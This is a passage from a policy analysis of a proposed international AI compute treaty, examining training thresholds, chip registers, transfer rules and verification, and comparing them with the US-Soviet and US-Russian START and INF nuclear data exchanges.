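Actual training runs of this kind are much smaller than the ones Rahman simulates. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treated the methods as a serious way around compute thresholds but described the likelihood of their use as uncertain. By then, start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The largest DiLoCo run that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B in 2026, produced a model with 72.7 billion parameters using 4.8×10²³ FLOP, about half of the Scher draft's limit. Rahman fitted the simulator mainly to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated to up to 250 times as many. The case that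 small sites could break a 10²⁴ FLOP limit is therefore strong, but the estimates for 10²⁶ FLOP are much less certain.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* also describes a simpler trick, dividing a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a part below the reporting threshold. This would work better against national reporting rules than against the Scher draft, under which the cloud companies' clusters would already be registered and monitored.

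Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) regards this as the strongest sceptical position and warns that large training runs could lose their physical visibility within a decade. For now, how hard a limit is to evade depends on where it is set. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, an evader would have to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips and staff thousands of sites, which would be difficult to keep secret. Breaking a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only two rooms and a budget that many small companies could afford.

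### How quickly the line goes out of date

Any size threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, as mentioned earlier, about five H100s could do one year from now what 16 can do today, and about two could do it two years from now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a great deal of hardware from the start.

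The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they found the compute required halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the slow end, five chips would match today's 16 after two years, and at the fast end one chip would be more than enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the rate at two to six times a year.

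Newer work disagrees on whether this estimate is too high or too low. MIRI thinks recent data show a much faster fall in the compute needed for a given capability. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the gains depend heavily on scale. They tested the main innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 by removing them one at a time from small training runs. Together with other innovations from the literature, these accounted for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Over eleven years, that is at most about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, training that takes 16 chips today would still take about seven in two years.

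If this pattern holds, a threshold for small clusters would last longer than the average rate suggests. However, 10²⁴ FLOP is large for an experiment of this kind, and there is little evidence at scales in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less computation, but had too few models of widely different sizes to test whether scale matters.

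Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention like it would almost immediately make two chips about as useful as 16 are now.

The draft responds to this problem by letting its technical body lower the thresholds and by restricting research to stop methods from improving. Lowering the threshold would not be enough by itself. With the required compute falling threefold each year, moving from 16 chips to 8 would offset less than eight months of progress, and the threshold would have to drop to a single H100 within about two and a half years. If research restrictions slowed improvement to the 50% a year that Rahman assumes, the move to 8 would offset about 20 months of progress, and the threshold would reach one chip after almost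 seven years. That delay would be useful, but Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades. Lowering the threshold could not keep up for that long, so the research restrictions would have to stop progress almost completely.

Cheaper hardware also makes a low threshold harder to maintain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If that continued for ten years, hardware as fast as 16 H100s would cost roughly $36,000 instead of $500,000. Many more private buyers would then own clusters that must be declared, at the same time as better methods made it more important to lower the threshold.

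### Does computation measure danger?

All these thresholds use computation as a stand-in for what an AI system can do. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Researchers have found regular relationships between training computation and how well a model predicts text, but text prediction is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities. Those relationships also hold only if methods and data stay the same.

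Published training figures show that a model's capability is only loosely related to its training compute. Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of the figure for Grok 4, although both were frontier models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in mid-2025, used only 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. Models can also perform better after training if users let them compute for longer on each question, and a limit on training compute doesn't count that additional computation.

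The Scher draft deals with this uncertainty by setting its limit below all of these models. Its ban begins at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a five-hundredth of that used for Grok 4. Existing law is much more permissive. Rahman notes that the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and that a California law regulates developers who exceed 10²⁶. One reader of MIRI's post warned that officials might reject a ban on models that current rules do not treat as frontier systems.

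The 10²⁷ FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's plan was meant to leave room above the frontier, and when it was proposed, no model with a public estimate had reached it. The largest runs of 2026 may already exceed it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. One year of such growth from Grok 4 would give 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP, though this is only a projection because public figures for the newest models are scarce.

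MIRI argues for a low limit because one that is too high could allow a catastrophe, while one that is too low only wastes useful AI. This is a good reason for caution, but not a way to find a safe number. Another reader thought that 10²⁰ FLOP, about what one H100 can perform in a day, might be enough for superintelligence. A register of clusters would be useless in that case, and the reader concluded that no plan should depend on enforcing such a limit. MIRI describes the choice of 10²⁴ as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence below that level with the methods and data that existed before the agreement.

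## What the register contains and how it is kept current

A state must describe the clusters it declares in a form that others can check. Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules for this. Each party would send a register of its covered chip clusters to the coalition's technical body, the CTB, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and then send an updated register at least every 90 days.

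### What an entry contains

The register must give the location, type and quantity of the AI chips in each cluster, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and their interconnects, the links that join them. The draft doesn't include a model form. An entry for an invented site might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Northmoor Data Center, Hall 2, with street address and coordinates |
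| Chip type | Nvidia H100, 80 GB |
| Quantity | 1,024 chips in 128 servers |
| Serial numbers | Attached list of 1,024 numbers |
| Interconnects | Eight chips linked inside each server; servers linked at 400 gigabits per second per chip |

Inspectors can work out from the type and quantity of chips that Northmoor could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over 11 days. The interconnects show how well the chips could work together on one large training run. Serial numbers make it harder to count the same chip twice. Without them, a state that had secretly removed half its chips could show inspectors the remaining half at two sites in turn.

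Article V does not require the owner's name or the cluster's purpose, so someone with only the register could not tell whether Northmoor belonged to a cloud company or a government ministry.

### Keeping the count right between updates

The draft requires at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, within a country or across a border, because updates every 90 days would not be enough by themselves. If 1,000 H100s left a declared site the day after an update, someone could use them to finish seven forbidden training runs before the next update. The CTB must approve each planned transfer, and inspectors may watch it. In an emergency, a state can move chips first and give notice as soon as practicable, after which the CTB checks that the transfer happened as reported.

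Together, these rules let the CTB calculate how many chips should be at a site on any day:

expected chips = last count + approved arrivals − approved departures − certified destructions

If the formula gives 1,024 chips and an inspector finds 1,020, the state must explain the four missing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this kind of lifelong record to nuclear material accountancy and rates a chip registry as feasible in the near term. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometer generation, which makes enforcement easier.

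The calculation can be no more accurate than the first count. Rahman thinks a registry that requires reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning is a strong defence against training spread over many small sites, because such training needs more chips in total. However, newer methods can combine different kinds of chips in one training run, so an evader could add old, unregistered chips to registered ones and exceed a training limit without the regulator noticing.

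The transfer rule is also broader than Scher and colleagues seem to have intended. As written, it covers a laboratory that buys a single AI chip. Yet they write in their notes that they chose not to register every loose chip and sale, and another paragraph commits states only to "reasonable efforts" to monitor such sales. Negotiators could limit the rule to chips entering or leaving declared facilities, but that would make it easier to build an undeclared cluster from small purchases.

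### One batch of chips from purchase to destruction

Suppose the company that runs Northmoor buys 64 new H100s. The CTB coordinates the tracking of new chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared cluster. It would normally approve a sale within or between parties and refuse one to a state outside the agreement. The government gives its 14 days' notice. If the chips come from abroad, both governments also agree with the CTB on the route, who holds the chips on the way and who receives them. Northmoor now has 1,088 chips, and the next update lists the 64 new serial numbers.

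Two years later, the company sells 32 of the chips to an operator in another city. The same notice and approval rules apply, and the count at Northmoor falls to 1,056 when they leave.

Then four of the remaining chips fail. The draft treats a broken chip as a working one, so the register still shows 1,056. The draft has no separate procedure for repairs, so sending the four to an outside workshop seems to count as a transfer, which requires 14 days' notice and approval in each direction. The workshop also needs the CTB's permission to salvage parts from one chip to mend another. This would be slow for a large data center that regularly replaces failed hardware. Standing permission for approved workshops would help, but inspectors would have to watch those workshops closely, since an owner could report working chips as broken to get them out of the building.

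If the workshop repairs two chips and gives up on the others, those others must be destroyed by an approved method under supervision. The total falls to 1,054 only after the state then submits a destruction certificate to the CTB. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

### Moving chips into declared facilities

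Every covered cluster must also be in a declared facility that inspectors can reach, because Scher and colleagues do not trust remote monitoring of today's chips. One suggested test is whether a team could reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. States would also try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers, because mixing them could make it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. But many data centers do mix them, and Scher and colleagues concede that separating them may not be worth the trouble.

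The rules for a cluster depend on its size. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are if their owners install the necessary security and monitoring equipment. If a building can't be made secure, its chips have to move. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into a manageable number of larger facilities. The draft has no general rule for clusters between these sizes. Their treatment would presumably depend on how easily each site could be secured. Groups of chips too small to count as covered clusters can stay outside declared facilities, provided nobody pools them, rotates them between sites to avoid monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training.

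Monitoring requires only access to the chips, so owners would keep title to them. Owners who had to move their chips would use them remotely, much as cloud customers use rented machines. Governments would not have to buy every cluster, and owners would have less reason to hide one. Governments could still offer to buy chips outright, or subsidise electricity for owners who agreed to move theirs. But title would be worth less than it is now, because owners could no longer freely choose where to keep their chips or when to sell them.

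Consolidation might eventually become unnecessary if chips had secure monitoring devices built in. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these devices would take two to five years to develop. They think refitting existing chips could take another year or two if states already knew where the chips were.

### Two timetables in one draft

Article V gives states 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every covered cluster. But in Appendix D of the same paper, Scher and colleagues expect the work to take up to two years:

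| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Article V deadline | Date expected in Appendix D | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 120 | Day 1 | Under 28 hours |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 120 | Day 10 | 28 hours to 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 120 | Day 100 | 12 to 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Day 120 | Year 2 | 117 days to 2 years |

The conflict is partly about what must happen by each date. Appendix D requires owners to report all covered clusters to their own governments from the first day, and governments should have received and shared these reports by day 100. The later dates allow time to find owners who did not report and to bring their chips under monitoring. A state could therefore submit a long register by day 120 and still break Article V if it had not yet found and moved the remaining small clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that to take about 20 months longer.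 Moving chips may also require new buildings to house them.

An incomplete register is supposed to be a warning sign, but if nearly every state misses the deadline, rivals can't easily tell a slow government from a dishonest one. A phased deadline would fix this by requiring states to declare each group of clusters by the time a competent government could be expected to have found it. Inspectors would also go to the largest sites first. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would cover most chips quickly, because a small number of sites hold the vast majority of them, though most clusters would take longer.

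For the largest clusters, phasing would be stricter than the present text, which lets a state wait 120 days before declaring a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The training ban would already apply, but an undeclared cluster of that size could complete about a thousand training runs at the banned level in that time, or two the size of Grok 4's. Under the Appendix D timetable, inspectors would arrive on the first day. That is realistic only if governments prepare in advance, and Scher and colleagues assume that governments would be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement took effect.

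As with a size threshold that starts high and falls, smaller clusters would have more time to cheat. A cluster just under 10,000 could finish eight forbidden runs by day 10, and one just under 1,000 could finish eight by day 100. One just under 100 could finish six in two years. Its owner could also use that time to divide the chips among sites too small to declare. Article V forbids this, but inspectors would have trouble proving it if they had never seen the original cluster. A better compromise would keep an early reporting deadline for every covered cluster and phase in only the inspections and moves. Failure to report would then be a clear breach from the start, while honest owners of small clusters would have time to relocate them.

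### Who would see the register

Article X requires the CTB to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results. The two governments could then compare the declarations with their own intelligence. In the September draft, published online as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, states send their registers to the international agency, but no clause provides for sharing them with the United States and China.

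The United States and China would at least each receive the other's information. If Japan joined, it would in effect give China the locations and contents of all its covered clusters, with no equivalent right to see China's register. Companies would have a similar complaint, because how an operator links its chips can be a trade secret. The draft requires the CTB to protect commercial secrets, but the CTB must also give everything to the US and Chinese governments, so it can't protect those secrets from them.

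### A list of sites is also a list of targets

A government may worry that an enemy could use the register to plan an attack, and it has some reason to, because the drafts treat the vulnerability of declared sites as an advantage. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* argues in its notes that gathering equipment in a few places makes it easier to strike if a state breaks its promises. It cites the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran agreed to keep its working enrichment centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow. Israel and the United States struck both sites in June 2025. The November notes refer more mildly to disabling sites, but Article XII still permits cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. Even a state that intended to comply might fear that a rival would use the register in an unrelated war.

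The usual reply is that large sites are already known. Scher and colleagues argue that data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise assumes that large clusters would very likely be known under an agreement, and that secret ones might be small. Recent attacks show that an enemy doesn't need a treaty register to find a data center. In September 2026, Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline months after being hit in the Iran war, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) had said that Iran's strategy of inflicting economic pain exposed such sites as a weakness.

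This reply is convincing for the largest data centers but weaker for the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, could locate only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites, and the American and Chinese intelligence services presumably know of many more. But a less capable enemy would learn a great deal from a leaked register. Even at a well-known site, it would show which hall held the most powerful cluster.

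Consolidation also means that one strike could destroy chips that had previously been spread across dozens of buildings. Neither draft requires declared facilities to be far from cities, although Scher and colleagues accept that some may eventually have to move.

Negotiators could reduce the risk by limiting the information sent abroad. The United States and China could receive the location and total capacity of each cluster, for example, while the serial numbers and network layouts stayed at the site for inspectors to read. That would require changing the rule that the CTB must pass on everything it receives, and each government would have less to compare with its own intelligence.

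## What the START and INF data exchanges teach

From 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, told each other how many nuclear missiles they had, of what types and at which bases, and let each other's inspectors check. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied these exchanges as a model for registering AI chips. The lists included the bases each side would most want to destroy in a war, so the fear of giving an enemy a list of targets did not prevent agreement.

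The first US-Soviet arms limits, the SALT I agreements of 1972, required no inspections because the Soviets feared espionage. Each side counted the other's missiles with its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. Even after the START and INF data exchanges began, both countries still collected most of their information this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The exchanges added details that satellites could not detect.

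### The first inventories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, the two sides exchanged an inventory of these missiles, their launchers and related buildings and equipment as of 1 November 1987.

Inspectors then checked the inventory on site. These baseline inspections took place 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Federation of American Scientists counts 117 at Soviet sites and 34 at American ones. By June 1994, American inspectors had carried out 749 inspections of all kinds, and their Soviet and Russian counterparts 554. The two sides had destroyed every missile on the elimination list,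 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

Each side also watched the other's missile factories. A team of 30 monitors lived beside a plant that had a fence and sensors around its perimeter. They could not go inside, but anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a gate where they could measure it or, if necessary, X-ray it. Baker suggests similar monitoring at chip factories. It would be harder there, because a valuable batch of chips fits in a suitcase.

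START I, signed in 1991, covered long-range missiles and bombers. The two sides were reducing these weapons but not abolishing them, so they needed an accurate count for as long as the treaty lasted. According to the treaty text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, a new memorandum of data assigned a number of warheads to each existing type of missile. Ten missiles of a type listed with four warheads counted as 40 warheads, however many they actually carried. Diagrams of each declared site marked the area that inspectors could search. Mobile missiles carried permanent identifying numbers.

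The two governments also shared telemetry, the measurements that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. This data helped each side work out how many warheads a new type of missile could carry. START I banned encrypting, jamming or otherwise hiding these signals, with up to 11 exceptions a year.

START I allowed either side, in a crisis, to scatter its forces to protect them from attack and to suspend almost the entire verification system while it did so. The right to move weapons before a war presumably made it easier to disclose their locations in peacetime, but the owner of a data center can't move it to safety in the same way.

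### New START's running account

New START, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each government told the other twice a year how many warheads it had deployed in total and how many were on missiles at each base. Between these updates, it notified the other whenever a weapon changed location or status.

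Baker explains why figures for individual bases are useful even if the government reporting them might lie. If Russia reported only a national total, the United States would need to know about many Russian bases to disprove it. With a figure for each base, one inspection could expose a false report. The Scher draft has the same advantage because it asks for the number of chips in each cluster.

The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports that the United States and Russia exchanged 21,727 notifications in New START's first decade, about six a day, and carried out 328 inspections. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, so both must have used almost their full quota until the pandemic stopped inspections in spring 2020. In March 2012, the United States declared 1,737 deployed warheads and Russia 1,492, according to U.S. State Department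 slides. Ten years later, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* lists 1,515 American warheads on 686 missiles and bombers, and 1,474 Russian warheads on 526.

Critics thought that New START checked too little. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, complained that the Obama administration had given up the monitoring of missile factories, the ban on encrypting telemetry and the fixed warhead counts for each missile type in return for minor savings and convenience for the military. Accounts of the factory monitoring decision differ. Baker cites Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, as saying that the monitoring was expensive and not very useful. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that the Bush administration had agreed to end it and that Russia then refused American requests to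 bring it back. Negotiators of a chip register should therefore be careful about which checks they postpone or let lapse, since the other side may not agree to them later.

### One missile and one rack of chips

Suppose a Russian factory finishes a mobile missile, which has its own identifying number. Russia must notify the United States 48 hours before the missile leaves the plant, which gives the United States time to watch by satellite. When the missile arrives at its base and goes into service with four warheads, Russia sends another notification, and the next update raises the base's warhead total by four. If the missile later goes into storage, Russia reports the change, and the four warheads no longer count toward the deployed total.

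When American inspectors arrive at a Russian missile base, the Russians tell them how many warheads are on each deployed missile there, and the inspectors choose one missile to check. Its front end is open, but a soft cover hides the shapes underneath. The inspectors can count the covered objects without learning how the warheads are designed.

They may check up to ten missiles a year in this way. If one Russian missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of including at least one. A government cheating on a useful scale would face that risk every year.

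Most of the steps have an equivalent in the draft by Scher and colleagues when a GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips, is on its way to the fictional data center at Northmoor. For the inspection, Baker proposes that inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask the operator to show them those chips.

| Step | Missile under New START | Rack of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the factory | 48 hours' notice | At least 14 days' notice, and approval |
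| Identity | One number | 72 serial numbers, where available |
| Listing | Update every six months, by base | Update at least every 90 days, by cluster |
| Later moves | Notification | At least 14 days' notice, and approval |
| Inspection | Choose a missile and count its warheads | Choose serial numbers and find the chips |
| Result | Number of warheads, which the treaty limits | Number of chips, but not the FLOP they have performed |

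The analogy holds well until the last row. Inspectors can confirm that all 72 chips are at Northmoor, just as they can confirm that a missile is at its base. But New START limited warheads, so counting a missile's warheads showed whether it was as declared. The Scher draft limits training. This rack could reach the banned level in about ten weeks without any chip leaving the room, so an inspector who counted the chips before and after would not detect the violation.

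### Thousands of missiles, millions of chips

The two nuclear powers kept track of a few thousand objects. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for the world's frontier AI chips is 20.2 million. Inspectors could not look at each one, but they could use random samples. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, they would need to check roughly this many:

chips to check = 2.3 × chips on the register ÷ chips missing

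If all 20.2 million chips were on the register and someone had removed 10,000, inspectors would need to check about 4,700. If 1,000 were missing, they would need to check about 47,000. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine around 140,000 items a year when they take inventory at nuclear facilities, so both figures look manageable. But to catch the removal of 16 chips, the largest group of H100s that the Scher draft leaves undeclared, inspectors would need to check about 2.9 million.

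Random checks therefore protect a high training limit better than a low one, for which they work poorly. Seals and cameras would reduce the work, as they do in nuclear plants, because inspectors need not recount equipment that nobody has touched. It would also help that chips are concentrated in relatively few places. In 2023, Baker found estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, and the IAEA was already making about 2,900 inspections a year. None of these measures would find chips that a state had never registered, since their serial numbers could not turn up in a sample.

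### Private owners and ordinary uses

Most large AI clusters belong to companies with customers to serve and secrets to protect from competitors, whereas missiles belong to governments, which can order their own forces to let inspectors in. American commanders complained about the interruptions that START inspections caused, and New START's negotiators reduced the number of inspection types partly for that reason. A cloud company would have more to lose, because it would earn no revenue from servers it switched off for an inspection.

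The IAEA, which inspects commercial nuclear plants, is the better precedent for private owners. When governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-armed states volunteered to have their own commercial plants inspected, which reportedly greatly eased this worry. A chip register would face the same objection if it covered some countries' companies more strictly than others'.

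The IAEA is also the closer model for hardware with peaceful uses. A nuclear missile is only a weapon, so a government that cuts its arsenal gives up no electricity or medical research. Uranium and centrifuges, like chips, have legitimate uses that a treaty has to allow. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the agency's comprehensive safeguards. The agency's major failures were at secret sites. Enriching uranium also scatters tiny particles that the agency's inspectors can collect on a cloth, while a training run leaves no such trace in the building for chip inspectors to find.

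### Knowing what the hardware has done

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but no comparable method can detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Research into the inner workings of AI models has not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

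This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what models can do. It is weaker against a register, which requires only counting physical objects, and against a training limit, which depends on an amount of computation that inspectors could in principle measure, though they would still need a way to do so. Baker suggests a mechanism on the chip itself, such as a tamper-evident log of its activity, but the nuclear treaties offer no obvious model for checking software or computer hardware in this way.

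Telemetry is the closest precedent for monitoring chip activity, since it showed each side how the other's missiles performed as well as how many there were. But missiles broadcast their signals in the open, so the other side could record some of them independently and check them against the data it was given. A chip's activity stays inside the data center, so a rival would have to trust the log or the device that produced it.

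The soft cover on the missile is a more useful precedent. It let inspectors count the warheads and learn almost nothing else, and military officers on both sides accepted it. For chips, the equivalent would be a check that shows how much training took place without revealing the model or the data. Baker treats developing such checks as a condition for a workable treaty, and the study's optimistic conclusions depend on it.

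### How the exchanges ended

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in June 2001, but both sides still had to report changes to the data, as The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* notes. Thirteen years later, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. American intelligence had needed about five years from the start of the missile's development to make the accusation. Baker argues that this was probably soon enough, because the missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its tests, and because Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of them five years after the accusation.

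The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned sixteen days after the treaty ended. Even if inspections had continued, they might not have caught the Russian programme, because inspectors could visit only declared sites. Still, it makes little sense for inspection rights to expire before the ban does, and a chip treaty could make them last as long as the ban.

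New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused an American inspection (U.S. State Department, 2023). On 28 February 2023, Russia gave formal notice that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Vladimir Putin would resume participation only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and the United Kingdom into arms control talks. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but soon responded by withholding its own data, notifications and telemetry.

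Russia promised to keep to the limits anyway. In its 2025 report, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above them in 2024. But it thought that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, and it could not certify compliance. The department conceded that data and inspections would not have removed all doubt. Still, this is unusually direct evidence of what an exchange adds, because without one, satellites and spies could rule out a large violation but could not settle whether a small one had occurred.

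That was tolerable with missiles, and the department did not judge that the violations threatened American security. A small error in a chip count could matter far more. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 1% shortfall is 1,000 chips, enough to complete a forbidden training run in 12 days.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its limits if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump wanted a new and better treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Reports of what happened next conflict. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In *State Department Official*, Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary responsible for arms control, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the limits.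 After the six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were holding no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the State Department's yearly public reports on compliance ended with the treaty, so legislators and the public also lost information.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable. China never took part in the American and Russian exchanges. It held one meeting on nuclear arms control with the United States in November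 2023, then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. A chip register between Washington and Beijing would begin without the decades of practice that American and Russian inspectors had.

### How long rivals will keep exchanging data

Optimists point to that practice. In the Arms Control Association's *New START*, Gottemoeller recalled that the atmosphere at START inspections improved over the years and that the inspectors' motto became "It's not personal, it's about the treaty". Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI because each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. Governments could therefore start with a limited chip register and expand it when there is political will. Baker counts only one accusation of a serious secret violation across INF, START I and New START, and American intelligence detected the alleged violation.

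The record is less reassuring than that count suggests, because neither side is known to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. Nobody knows how well the system would have dealt with a determined attempt. Baker acknowledges this but also takes the absence of attempts as some evidence that both governments expected to be caught.

Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, draws the opposite lesson. Dodge argues that it was misleading for an official to say the United States saw no evidence of Russian violations if it could no longer monitor compliance. Dodge also rejects the idea that arms control can be separated from the wider US-Russian relationship, and thinks that helping to defeat Russia in Ukraine would have served the United States better than trying to preserve a failed agreement.

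The exchanges survived decades of mistrust, and even the invasion of Ukraine did not stop them at once. By early April 2022, six weeks into the full-scale war, the running total of notifications had reached 23,609. Ordinary rivalry therefore doesn't prove that a chip register would fail. But Russia's decision to suspend its participation ended the flow of data in a day, and American objections that the suspension was illegal did not restore it. The Scher draft's exit rules would not help if a government stopped cooperating without formally leaving, as Russia did.

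Parties to an AI treaty would also have less time to respond to a missed update. Missile forces change slowly, and almost two years after Russia last provided data, the United States could still judge the size of Russia's arsenal fairly well. By contrast, a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training in about two months. The other parties would have to decide in advance how to respond, because they might not have time to negotiate after an update was missed.

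## Reporting what registered clusters are used for

100,000 H100s at their registered address could exceed the Scher draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. A treaty that caps training therefore also needs reports of what the chips are doing and a way to check those reports.

### The reporting chain in the Scher draft

Scher and colleagues propose separate rules for planned training and all other uses. Before anyone starts a training run of more than 10²² FLOP, the government responsible must report it to the coalition's technical body, the CTB. The report includes all training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. CTB staff may read the code and data at the site or through a secure channel, but inspectors may not take data away.

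American and Chinese inspectors then check that the code uses only techniques on a list approved by the CTB. A new technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research, which is one reason an estimate of the FLOP is not enough. Both inspectors must approve the run in writing before it starts. The CTB also approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during the run. It may monitor the run and ask for copies of the unfinished and finished model, and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

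The draft's Article VII covers all other work at declared sites. Governments must accept continuous checks on total chip use, but the CTB chooses the methods. For example, it could require operators to declare every workload, and then rerun some to check the declarations. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, as in a pause.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this last resort makes the whole system sufficient at declared sites, since an operator can cut the power to a building from a single point. Better monitoring would then only make shutdowns less frequent. This is technically right, but a government would find it hard to shut down a profitable data center merely because inspectors were unsure about it.

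A run on 10,000 H100s reaches the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 17 minutes, so many ordinary experiments at large sites would need approval from both governments. The CTB could ease this burden by exempting fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The draft also doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. If they don't, a developer could stop a run just short of 10²² FLOP, continue from there in a new run, and pass 10²⁴ after about a hundred unreported runs. Counting all the computation that has gone into a model would close this gap.

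### Licensing developers as well as approving runs

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan also require approval before large training runs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, both would license developers or users too, unlike the Scher draft. A regulator could then exclude an unreliable company altogether instead of judging its runs one at a time.

To check compliance, *A Narrow Path* would use on-site inspectors and require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Aguirre's plan would rely more on the chips' permission system and on mathematical proofs of how much computation a training run used.

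Both plans start regulating training at a thousand times the Scher draft's reporting level, so regulators would receive far fewer applications. But a licence only establishes who may train, so regulators would still have to find out how the chips were used.

### Accounting for a month of computing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting. A data center keeps a record of its chips' activity, and inspectors verify the record. The operator then has to show that too little unexplained time remains for a violation. The accounts can be kept in chip-hours, one chip-hour being one chip available for one hour:

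number of chips × hours = declared training + declared inference + idle time + unexplained time

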